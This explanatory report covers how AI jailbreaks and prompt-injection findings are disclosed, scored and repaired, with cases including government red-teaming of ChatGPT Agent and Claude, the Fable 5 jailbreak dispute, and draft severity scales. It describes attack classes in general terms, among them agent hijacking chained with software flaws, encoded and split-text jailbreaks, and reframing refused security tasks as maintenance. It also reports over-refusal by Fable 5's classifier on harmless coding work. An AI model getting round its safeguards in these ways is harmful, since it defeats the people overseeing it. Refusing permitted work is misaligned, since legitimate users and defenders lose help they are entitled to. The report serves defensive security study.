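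Speakers at the forum made similar requests, but one, Stig Palmquist, wanted only the minimum detail needed to understand and reproduce the flaw. Long AI-written reports make real findings harder to assess. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One added that engineers can spend longer deciding whether a flaw is exploitable than fixing it. About 80% of the AI-generated fixes that Nims discussed needed no changes from a human reviewer. When a flaw is this easy to fix, writing out a full exploitation path may not be worth the effort. The path is more useful when the fix takes a lot of work or when nobody can tell whether the report is genuine.

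### What withholding code still gains

Before a patch exists, withholding the details of a flaw still hides it from anyone who has not found it independently. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on free software, wondered on a security mailing list whether withholding them was still worthwhile. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop using embargoes for such flaws.

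In reply, Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, distinguished between flaws that a small model on a home computer can find and flaws that cost tens of thousands of dollars to find. Dahlman also argued that dropping the embargo would interrupt maintainers more often without speeding up fixes. The second point seems stronger, because criminals may not get hold of even an easily rediscovered flaw in the few days a repair takes.

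Withholding exploit code delays attackers much less once the patch is public. It may delay an attacker with a model as capable as Mythos Preview by less than an hour for the easiest flaws. The delay is longer for the 10 Firefox and 13 Windows flaws that the model failed to exploit, and for attackers who can't use such a model or won't spend the roughly $2,000 that each Windows exploit cost. Publishing working code spares all of these attackers the expense of developing an exploit. A short delay in publishing is therefore still worthwhile where customers update automatically within days, but it does little for hospitals or factories that take months.

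### How often anyone fixes findings from AI tests

The available figures come from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests. *The LLM Security Blind Spot* reports that customers had resolved only 21% of the serious findings from tests of applications built on language models, compared with 69% across all of Cobalt's tests. *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), which uses the following year's data, reports a rate of 38.4% for these applications, still the lowest for any type of system. The rate for application programming interfaces, through which programs exchange data, was 77.3%.

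Over the same period, the median time to resolve a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt treats this as a good sign, and it may be one, because the median for resolved findings can rise when customers start to fix harder problems they had left open.

Cobalt benefits from the impression that AI systems need more testing, and its customers may not be typical. They mostly build products on top of models, so many of them can't retrain the model when it is the source of the weakness. This may explain part of the low rate. The figures therefore don't measure how often model developers fix what testers report to them. Variants of an attack may also still work after a finding is resolved.

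### What nobody has measured for jailbreaks

None of these studies tracks published jailbreaks. A comparable study would need the date each prompt became public, the number of attempts to use it before and after that date, and the success rate of the original prompt and its variants after the developer responded. Outsiders can collect the dates and retest the prompts, but the developer has the logs of attempts.

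The study would compare public jailbreaks with similar ones that researchers reported privately. It should measure time from the day the developer first learned of each jailbreak, because starting from the fix would repeat the problem in Cyentia's data. Developers may respond faster to public jailbreaks, as Arora and colleagues found for software vendors, but they studied flaws that a patch could remove.

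The software results on attackers may not carry over either. Users of a hosted model receive no patch to compare with the old version, so withholding the prompt might protect a model for longer than withholding exploit code protects ordinary software. But pasting in a published prompt takes no technical skill, which could make publication more harmful. The amount of harm would be uncertain even with complete logs, because many people who try a public jailbreak are curious users or researchers, and someone who gets a dangerous answer may not act on it.

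## Government testers working with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of weaknesses that government testers had found in its systems. The testers came from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The accounts describe how individual findings went from attack to repair, which the data on published exploit code do not show. But both companies took part voluntarily and wrote the accounts themselves.

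### Two flaws that seemed useless to attackers

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, browses websites, runs code and can act on sites where the user has logged in. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new conventional software flaws, which CAISI found partly by using ChatGPT Agent itself. According to OpenAI, CAISI at first thought the product's other security measures made the flaws impossible to exploit. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this mistake to OpenAI's engineers instead.

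CAISI then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, a prompt injection that makes an agent act for the attacker. The combined attack got past several of OpenAI's AI-based protections and succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

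Hijacking was already a known risk for this product. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published at launch, gives results for the model without its other defences. The model ignored irrelevant or malicious instructions in 95% of one set of browser tests, but resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive data and send it out. CAISI's team had expertise in both language models and software. A specialist in language models alone might have recorded the hijacking as one more example of the known weakness, while a software specialist might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless.

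Working out the attack path showed that two low-priority software flaws together made an urgent problem, and it showed OpenAI more places to break the chain. OpenAI does not say which step it blocked, but it may have fixed one or both software flaws, since the repair was fast and nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to hijacking. If so, the problem was easy to repair because it depended on ordinary software flaws, even though the attack on the model had made it serious.

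The case also suggests that when testers judge a flaw unexploitable, they should record in the finding which protection makes it so. If someone later gets past that protection, the developer will know to look at the flaw again.

### Rounds of attack and repair

AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests.

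In ChatGPT Agent, such a jailbreak had to get past several safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower monitor, a reasoning model, checked whether each answer was safe to show. OpenAI also looked for and banned users who sought help with biological weapons. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor flagged 84% of the content it should have, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable.

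AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test versions in response to AISI's results. By the launch of ChatGPT Agent, government testers had found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing. Testing had started on an older model with earlier safeguards, but all seven attacks also worked on early versions of the new product. OpenAI said at launch that it had patched all seven and would give the testers the updated system to test again.

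By September, AISI had sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change its policy enforcement, and others to train its classifiers further. The right repair depended on how the attack worked. For example, AISI found configuration flaws that let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. Further training would not have fixed these, because a classifier can't block text it never receives. Other attacks were jailbreaks that the monitors failed to detect, and OpenAI used them both to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement. An attacker could have obtained the same dangerous answer by either route, so engineers could not have worked out what to repair from a report containing only the answer.

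According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Near the end of the period, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. AISI could continue because OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI's testers, but a real attacker would probably have been banned.

This is good evidence that attacks became harder to develop, but universal attacks were still possible. The protection from bans also depends on the attacker developing the jailbreak on OpenAI's service, because someone who receives a finished jailbreak or develops it on a freely downloadable model sets off far fewer flags. The LessWrong post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* objects that readers can't tell how hard it is to find new vulnerabilities after OpenAI fixed the ones testers found. AISI's later judgement partly answers this, but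 AISI gave no number of hours or attempts.

### Patching an exploit or redesigning against a class

CAISI and AISI also tested Constitutional Classifiers, the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude models, before and after release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five of their findings. The table's last column is an interpretation of Anthropic's descriptions.

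| Class of weakness | Anthropic's response | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that misled the classifier with false annotations | Patched the vulnerabilities | Patch |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to avoid detection | Restructured the safeguards | Redesign against a class |
| Ciphers and character substitutions that disguised requests | Improved detection to cover disguised content whatever the encoding | Broader detection |
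| Harmful text split into pieces that looked harmless | Made targeted improvements to the filters | Targeted improvement |
| An automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was using the result to improve its safeguards | Work in progress |

Anthropic chose to redesign the part of its system that made the encoded jailbreak possible, rather than patch it, because it wanted to deal with the underlying class of vulnerability. A patch stops a particular exploit and perhaps its close variants, but an attacker who finds one encoding blocked can try another. CyberScoop reported that the jailbreak was too severe to patch, but severity is a weaker reason to redesign, because a severe flaw can sometimes have a simple patch. Anthropic's account gives no severity rating.

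Redesigning a system usually takes longer than patching it, and testers then have to repeat earlier attacks, because the new design may have lost protections that the old one had. A developer may therefore want to patch an exploit on the day it learns of it and redesign the system later. OpenAI's quick repair of ChatGPT Agent stopped CAISI's attack chain, but the company did not say whether it had also made it harder to combine software flaws and hijacking in similar ways.

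Reworded versions of the original attack may be enough to retest a patch, but retesting a redesign requires attacks of the same class that work differently. Anthropic claims to block disguised content whatever the encoding, and testing that claim would require encodings the developers had never seen. Anthropic published no success rates from before or after any of the five responses, and did not say whether the government testers had tried the same class of attack on the redesigned safeguards.

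### What the testers could see

The testers had far more information than an ordinary attacker would. The table compares their access with what the two companies published.

| Subject | What government testers received | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected | That testers used such versions |
| Safeguard design | Unreleased prototypes from both companies, and Anthropic's documents on its architecture and known vulnerabilities | A general description of the layers |
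| Content rules | Internal policies, including Anthropic's lists of prohibited requests and grading criteria | Broad categories of prohibited content |
| Decisions on each attempt | The written reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, and live scores from Anthropic's classifiers | Average accuracy on some of OpenAI's test sets |
| Enforcement | OpenAI accounts without bans, and the option to disable some mitigations | That OpenAI bans users who seek dangerous material |
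| Attacks | The complete attacks, which the testers had written | Classes of attack, a few counts and one success rate |

A live score speeds up an attack because the tester can see whether a change has helped even when the classifier still blocks the request. Switching off layers helps even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has three layers and each new variant of an attack has a 1 in 20 chance of getting past any one of them. Getting past all three at once would take 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, attempts on average. Attacking one layer at a time would take about 20 attempts per layer, or 60 in all, provided the three successful variants also worked together. Combining them may be hard in practice, but the tester could still need far fewer attempts.

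This access makes the number of findings a poor measure of the danger from real attackers. OpenAI said that malicious users would have found it much harder to reach some of AISI's findings. But a safeguard that holds up against these well-informed testers gives more assurance than one that holds up against outsiders. Both companies thought the access was worthwhile. Anthropic also credited the more complex discoveries to long collaboration, with daily contact at critical times.

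Other tests of ChatGPT Agent found less than AISI's did, though the comparison is rough. Sixteen experts with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI fixed each one or decided that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, which defeated some layers of defense but not all. AISI had more information and more time, and worked partly on earlier versions, so access alone can't explain why it found more universal attacks.

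OpenAI withheld the details of prompt injection attacks and the resulting repairs to avoid giving attackers "a roadmap". That is a good reason to keep prompts and filter settings private, but a much weaker reason to omit the number of attempts, the hours a tester needed, or the success rate after a repair. For example, *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that the speaker's team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Readers can see from these figures how narrow the strong protection is without learning how to defeat it.

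### Who chose the cases

OpenAI and Anthropic decided which findings to describe, and neither described a failed fix. AISI's public statement, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms that AISI had in-depth access but refers readers to the companies for the findings. CyberScoop's article also relies on the two companies' posts for the findings. The claim that AISI thought OpenAI's safeguards were much stronger comes from OpenAI too.

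The most precise figure in the two posts is the 50% success rate of CAISI's attack chain. OpenAI did not publish a success rate for the chain after the repair, or the number of attempts behind the 50% figure. Still, even five successes in ten attempts would show that the attack was serious.

There is also no comparison group, so the accounts don't show how much slower or worse the repairs would have been with less attack detail. OpenAI's other tests of its biological safeguards, which took more than 5,000 hours, might eventually have found some of the same weaknesses. The benefit of detailed reports also can't be separated from that of frequent meetings, early prototypes or the attention a government partner receives. The accounts do show that CAISI's chain led to a repair and that AISI's reports led to several different kinds of repair.

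### Later tests report more failures

OpenAI's 2026 tests covered jailbreaks for cyberattacks, and the published results are less favorable. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks in which the model acted over many steps. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. This is an unusually frank statement about a retest, and it means readers have no independent evidence that the updates stopped the jailbreak.

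AISI then tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently with little loss of ability. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

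The same document has a rare before-and-after measurement, for a jailbreak that OpenAI found with its own automated attacks. OpenAI tested it on a set of cybersecurity tasks:

| Condition | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak and no blocking | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak against the original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak against the improved safeguards | 0% |

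The jailbreak hardly reduced the model's ability, so the safeguards caused the fall from 83% to 10%. Further mitigations then stopped this attack on all the tasks tested. But OpenAI gives the final rate only for this attack, and AISI was finding others that worked. The time needed to find a new jailbreak is at least as important as the success rate of one already found, because a company could truthfully report a drop to 0% for each of a dozen jailbreaks while testers continued to find new ones in an afternoon.

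OpenAI came closer to a full retest with GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of previously reported jailbreaks, systematic variations on them and searches for new methods. None of the old cyber jailbreaks or their variations produced a successful exploit on the benchmark. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations and continued to test them. Four private testing organisations found no jailbreaks that met the severity criteria. These results suggest real progress, though OpenAI set those criteria.

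According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, CAISI later tested both the original and the revised safeguards on Fable 5. CAISI and AISI have also worked with the testing company Gray Swan and several AI developers to analyse attacks from a large public red-teaming competition, according to NIST. Competitions complement private tests because they show what many people with different methods can achieve.

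AISI may get less of this access in future. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had responded to Kelly's request for confirmation by publication.

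OpenAI used the same safeguards for GPT-6 Sol as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI had expected to find more jailbreaks in those safeguards. The new model itself resisted jailbreaks better, refusing 80% of a fixed set of cyber attacks compared with 59% for its predecessor, but OpenAI had built that set from attacks designed to defeat earlier models. AISI could still test the models after release, as CAISI did when it found the ChatGPT Agent chain, but by then anyone else could look for the same weaknesses.

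## The Fable 5 case: a dispute over what a finding showed

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the US government responded with export controls, which it had never before used to restrict an AI model. CAISI and OpenAI had agreed that the attack on ChatGPT Agent was serious, but there was no such agreement about this jailbreak. Most people who joined the argument had not read the report. What the public knows about it comes mainly from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist whom Anthropic asked to review it.

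### From release to restored access

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic limited it to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended on its safeguards.

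Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* gives the most detailed account of the next three days and relies largely on unnamed sources. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times, and the government had not objected. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials and shared its report. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

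Officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them. A source at Anthropic said that in a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it shut off both models for everyone.

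On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

Moussouris described the research in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she founded. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. When the model refused to look for security problems, they presented the task as ordinary maintenance and turned the output into test scripts by hand. According to Anthropic, the model also produced code in one case showing how to exploit a flaw.

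### The government's case

Amazon did not confirm that it had tested Fable 5. A spokesman told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that governments often consult the company about security risks because it is a leading cloud provider, and that it does not share the details. Amazon has therefore given no public account of how dangerous its researchers thought the finding was. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had something to lose by reporting the finding.

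Officials gave their reasons mostly through unnamed sources. They reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They were also reacting to a second researcher's claim to have jailbroken it. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Another source blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated, and said there would have been no order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

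The concern was reasonable. Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's safeguards would have had a model that Anthropic was unwilling to give the public. Officials acted within about a day, too little time to learn how much further the technique could go. There was also earlier evidence that the safeguards could fail. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic reported this in the model's safety documentation.

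Export controls, however, were a poor match for the concern. Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, and a nationality rule does not repair a safeguard. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had a version with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 went offline only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions require clear rules and consistent standards. He also questioned whether the administration's hostility toward Anthropic had influenced this decision.

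### What the finding did and did not establish

The disagreement concerned three parts of the finding.

| Part of the finding | US officials | Anthropic | Moussouris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's gain over existing tools | Mythos-level models pose a threat that others do not | Weaker models could do the same | Other capable models can do the same |
| Path from output to harm | Adversaries could do what the researchers did | The technique gave access only to routine defensive work | The output was for testing patches, and the researchers needed several manual steps to produce it |
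| Severity | A national security threat | A minor jailbreak | Not a bypass of the safeguards at all |

Anthropic's own tests are the best evidence of what an attacker would have gained. Many weaker models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. An attacker could therefore have used other models to get everything that Amazon's researchers obtained.

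But the tests don't show whether the technique could make Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos-level model can, because weaker models could also find the flaws in Amazon's test code. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on code with difficult, unpublished flaws and compare the results with those of Mythos 5 and weaker models. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but describes no test of this kind.

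Kahn (2026), the AI editor of *Fortune*, reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the most effective model for this work, so its view on that point was closer to the government's than to that of the signatories defending it.

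How easily the model's output could be turned into an attack was harder to judge. Moussouris argued that defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and that helping them is the most valuable thing an AI model can do for security. Kahn points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws. Moussouris herself told the Washington Examiner that the test scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code in a multistage process". How dangerous that is depends on how much of the work the model did and how much skill the remaining steps required. Moussouris emphasises the manual steps, while Anthropic acknowledges that the model wrote exploit code in one case. Recording in the finding whether the model or a person carried out each step would have narrowed this disagreement.

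Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 also don't fit well with its claim that the technique involved only routine defensive work. Anthropic's July description of its cyber safeguards treats finding flaws as low-risk if other models can already find them. It treats developing exploits as high-risk work that the classifiers should block, even though security professionals do it legitimately. The exploit demonstration seems to count as high-risk under these rules, regardless of how many other models could have written it.

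Anthropic's view of the severity depends on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside this margin, while a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Universal jailbreaks concern Anthropic most. Anthropic considered every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June to be minor. That reasonably describes the output Amazon obtained, but officials worried about what a more determined attacker might obtain.

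Later testing supports Anthropic's confidence in the safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could jailbreak Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, but the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. FAR.AI published these results four weeks after Fable 5 returned, so they probably describe the revised safeguards rather than the ones Amazon tested.

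The choice of reviewer added to the friction. Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, but an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", Kahn reports. A reviewer both sides had accepted in advance might have settled at least the factual questions sooner.

### The new classifier and its cost

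Anthropic thought the technique was harmless but worked with the government to train a new safety classifier to block it. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic doesn't say so in its own account.

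The figure covers the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no block rate for variants and does not say how many attempts it made, so readers can't tell whether the classifier detects the general approach or mainly the version Amazon reported.

Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 also limits what the classifier can achieve, because Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws. A user whose request is blocked may get much the same answer from Opus 4.8 unless that model's own safeguards intervene. The new classifier therefore protects mainly against people using the technique to find flaws that Opus 4.8 cannot find, and Amazon's report did not show that anyone could do this.

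In exchange, Anthropic says, the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though the company does not say how much more often. Fable 5 was already strict before the change. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the original version because it refused some test prompts or passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, it fell back to the older model 100% of the time.

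Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The 99% figure suggests that the behaviour could be fixed, at least for the original technique, but the additional false alarms support her prediction about defenders. In July she wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the organisations most in need of help would suffer most, because few of them would ever qualify for Mythos. Attackers could meanwhile use foreign or open-weight models.

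This argument is strongest for flaws that many models can find, because blocking Fable 5 then inconveniences defenders and barely affects attackers. For flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find, the classifier denies attackers a capability they can't easily replace, but defenders without access to Mythos lose it too. Anthropic has published nothing that would let outsiders compare the effect on attackers with the effect on defenders.

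### How the draft severity scale works

Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers will therefore keep receiving jailbreak reports and have to decide which are urgent. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

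The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer finds the level by rating the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
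| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works for many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

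The first axis, capability gain, concerns hacking skill, and a jailbreak that helps experts scores higher on it than one that helps only beginners. The third, ease of weaponization, concerns skill at getting results from a language model. Capability gain is lower if the output contains many false leads that only an expert could recognise, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

The scorer adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. There is one exception. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. With *g*, *b*, *w* and *d* for the four scores in the order of the table, and *B* for the rule that converts a total into a level:

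- provisional level = 0 if *g* = 0, and *B*(*g* + *b* + *w* + *d*) otherwise
- final level ≥ provisional level

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a request for a harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

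The provisional level is a floor, so the scorer can raise it but never lower it. The draft suggests three grounds for raising it. The first is that a particular output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The second is that there is no near-term mitigation. The third is that the jailbreak combines with other open findings to create a much greater risk, as happened when CAISI combined the two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with hijacking.

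The floor prevents a developer from calculating a high level and then explaining it away, but one who wants a lower result can still argue for lower scores on the axes.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw, made public in December 2021, in a widely used logging program. In two of its three hypothetical examples, both set in that month, a jailbreak makes a model find the flaw when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is therefore high, and Anthropic rates both examples more severe than the third.

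In the third example, a jailbreak makes a present-day model find the same flaw. The flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. Across the three examples, the model does essentially the same thing and only the tools available to everyone else change.

The same rule would give Amazon's finding a CJS-0 if the scorer accepted Anthropic's tests on weaker models. The simplicity of the technique would not affect the score. If further testing had shown that the technique could also be used to find flaws that only Mythos can find, the capability gain would no longer be zero and the other axes would count. The rating would then depend on an experiment that neither side described in public. Scorers should try a jailbreak on difficult tasks before giving it a zero, because the person who reported it may have tried only easy ones.

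Because the baseline moves, a rating also needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. A jailbreak rated CJS-3 in July could deserve a lower rating in December only because another company had released a comparable model.

Weak safeguards on other models could have the same effect. Suppose a competitor's model is as capable as Fable 5 and an attacker can jailbreak it for $300. If that model counts as an existing tool, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little and scores low. The low score correctly measures what the attacker gains from the second jailbreak, but readers could miss that attackers already have a dangerous capability.

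### Secrecy and missing mitigations

A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability. This is partly reasonable because fewer attackers can use a secret technique, and the score gives developers a reason to cooperate with people who report privately. But others can still find the same jailbreak, just as different people found and reported the same software bug.

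The draft's wording also gives two conflicting scores to a jailbreak that is easy to find but known only from a private report: the full score because it might as well be public, and zero because the reporter has kept it secret. Amazon's technique fits this case on Moussouris's description, since the researchers asked for things that defenders ordinarily ask for. The draft could avoid the conflict by scoring how hard a technique is to find separately from whether it has leaked. The scorer could then update the second score when an embargo ends.

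The lack of a mitigation is not scored on its own axis. It is only an optional reason to raise the level, so two scorers could agree on every score and still assign different levels to a jailbreak that nobody can fix. In the earlier illustrative calculation, publication led to by far the most attacks when no fix existed. An unfixable jailbreak with a low rating could therefore be especially risky to publish, and anyone deciding how much detail to release would need to know whether a fix exists as well as the level.

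The axes also don't measure a mitigation's drawbacks or the risk that remains after it is applied. The Fable 5 classifier shows why both matter, because a developer with a 99% block rate still has to decide how many harmless requests it is willing to refuse.

### Who decides the score

Under the draft, a developer could rate jailbreaks of its own model, and a high rating would create work for the developer. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers already contest the severity of findings and set their own timetables for updating safeguards.

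Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies it evaluates will lack credibility, and that it would be better run by an independent body such as OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of the OWASP project, but companies that score themselves still have a conflict of interest.

CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from different developers, and judge the severity. This would have addressed the main gap in the Fable 5 evidence, provided the testers also used harder tasks. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic is a reason to publish the method and scores, so that outsiders can check whether the government treats all developers alike.

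The four axes in the CNAS proposal are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three resemble Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth, which has no direct equivalent, records whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task by an agent. It would have distinguished AISI's first Fable 5 jailbreak from the later version that worked in agent tasks.

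Neither set of axes accounts for where a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a jailbreak that works on both a customer-service chatbot and an agent with access to a company's live systems, but is far more dangerous on the agent. Ordinary software had a similar problem with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Organisations used the basic score to decide what to repair first, although it doesn't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies.

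### From one company's draft to an industry proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes, so the Forum seems to have built on the earlier draft.

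The proposal extends the idea beyond Anthropic and its partners, but it is not yet an adopted standard, and the Forum's members develop the models that it would rate. Agreement among developers would not bind the government either. In June an official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. That requirement depends on the model's capability rather than on any particular jailbreak, so a company could show that a finding was CJS-0 and still face restrictions on the model.

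## Reviews of published reports and interviews with testers

Most people who argued about Fable 5 had never read Amazon's report. Readers of published AI safety reports are often in a similar position, because developers leave out much of what testers found and how they themselves responded. Some reviewers have compared what different developers publish, and METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has also read private versions of some reports. Interviews with people who run tests or receive findings help explain why a weakness can remain unfixed even after a clear report.

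### Six early red-team exercises

Feffer and colleagues compared six testing exercises from the early years of generative AI. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a group of models tested at the hacker conference DEF CON. The public could see examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six. In one of those three, Anthropic released a dataset of 38,961 attacks to help others test their models.

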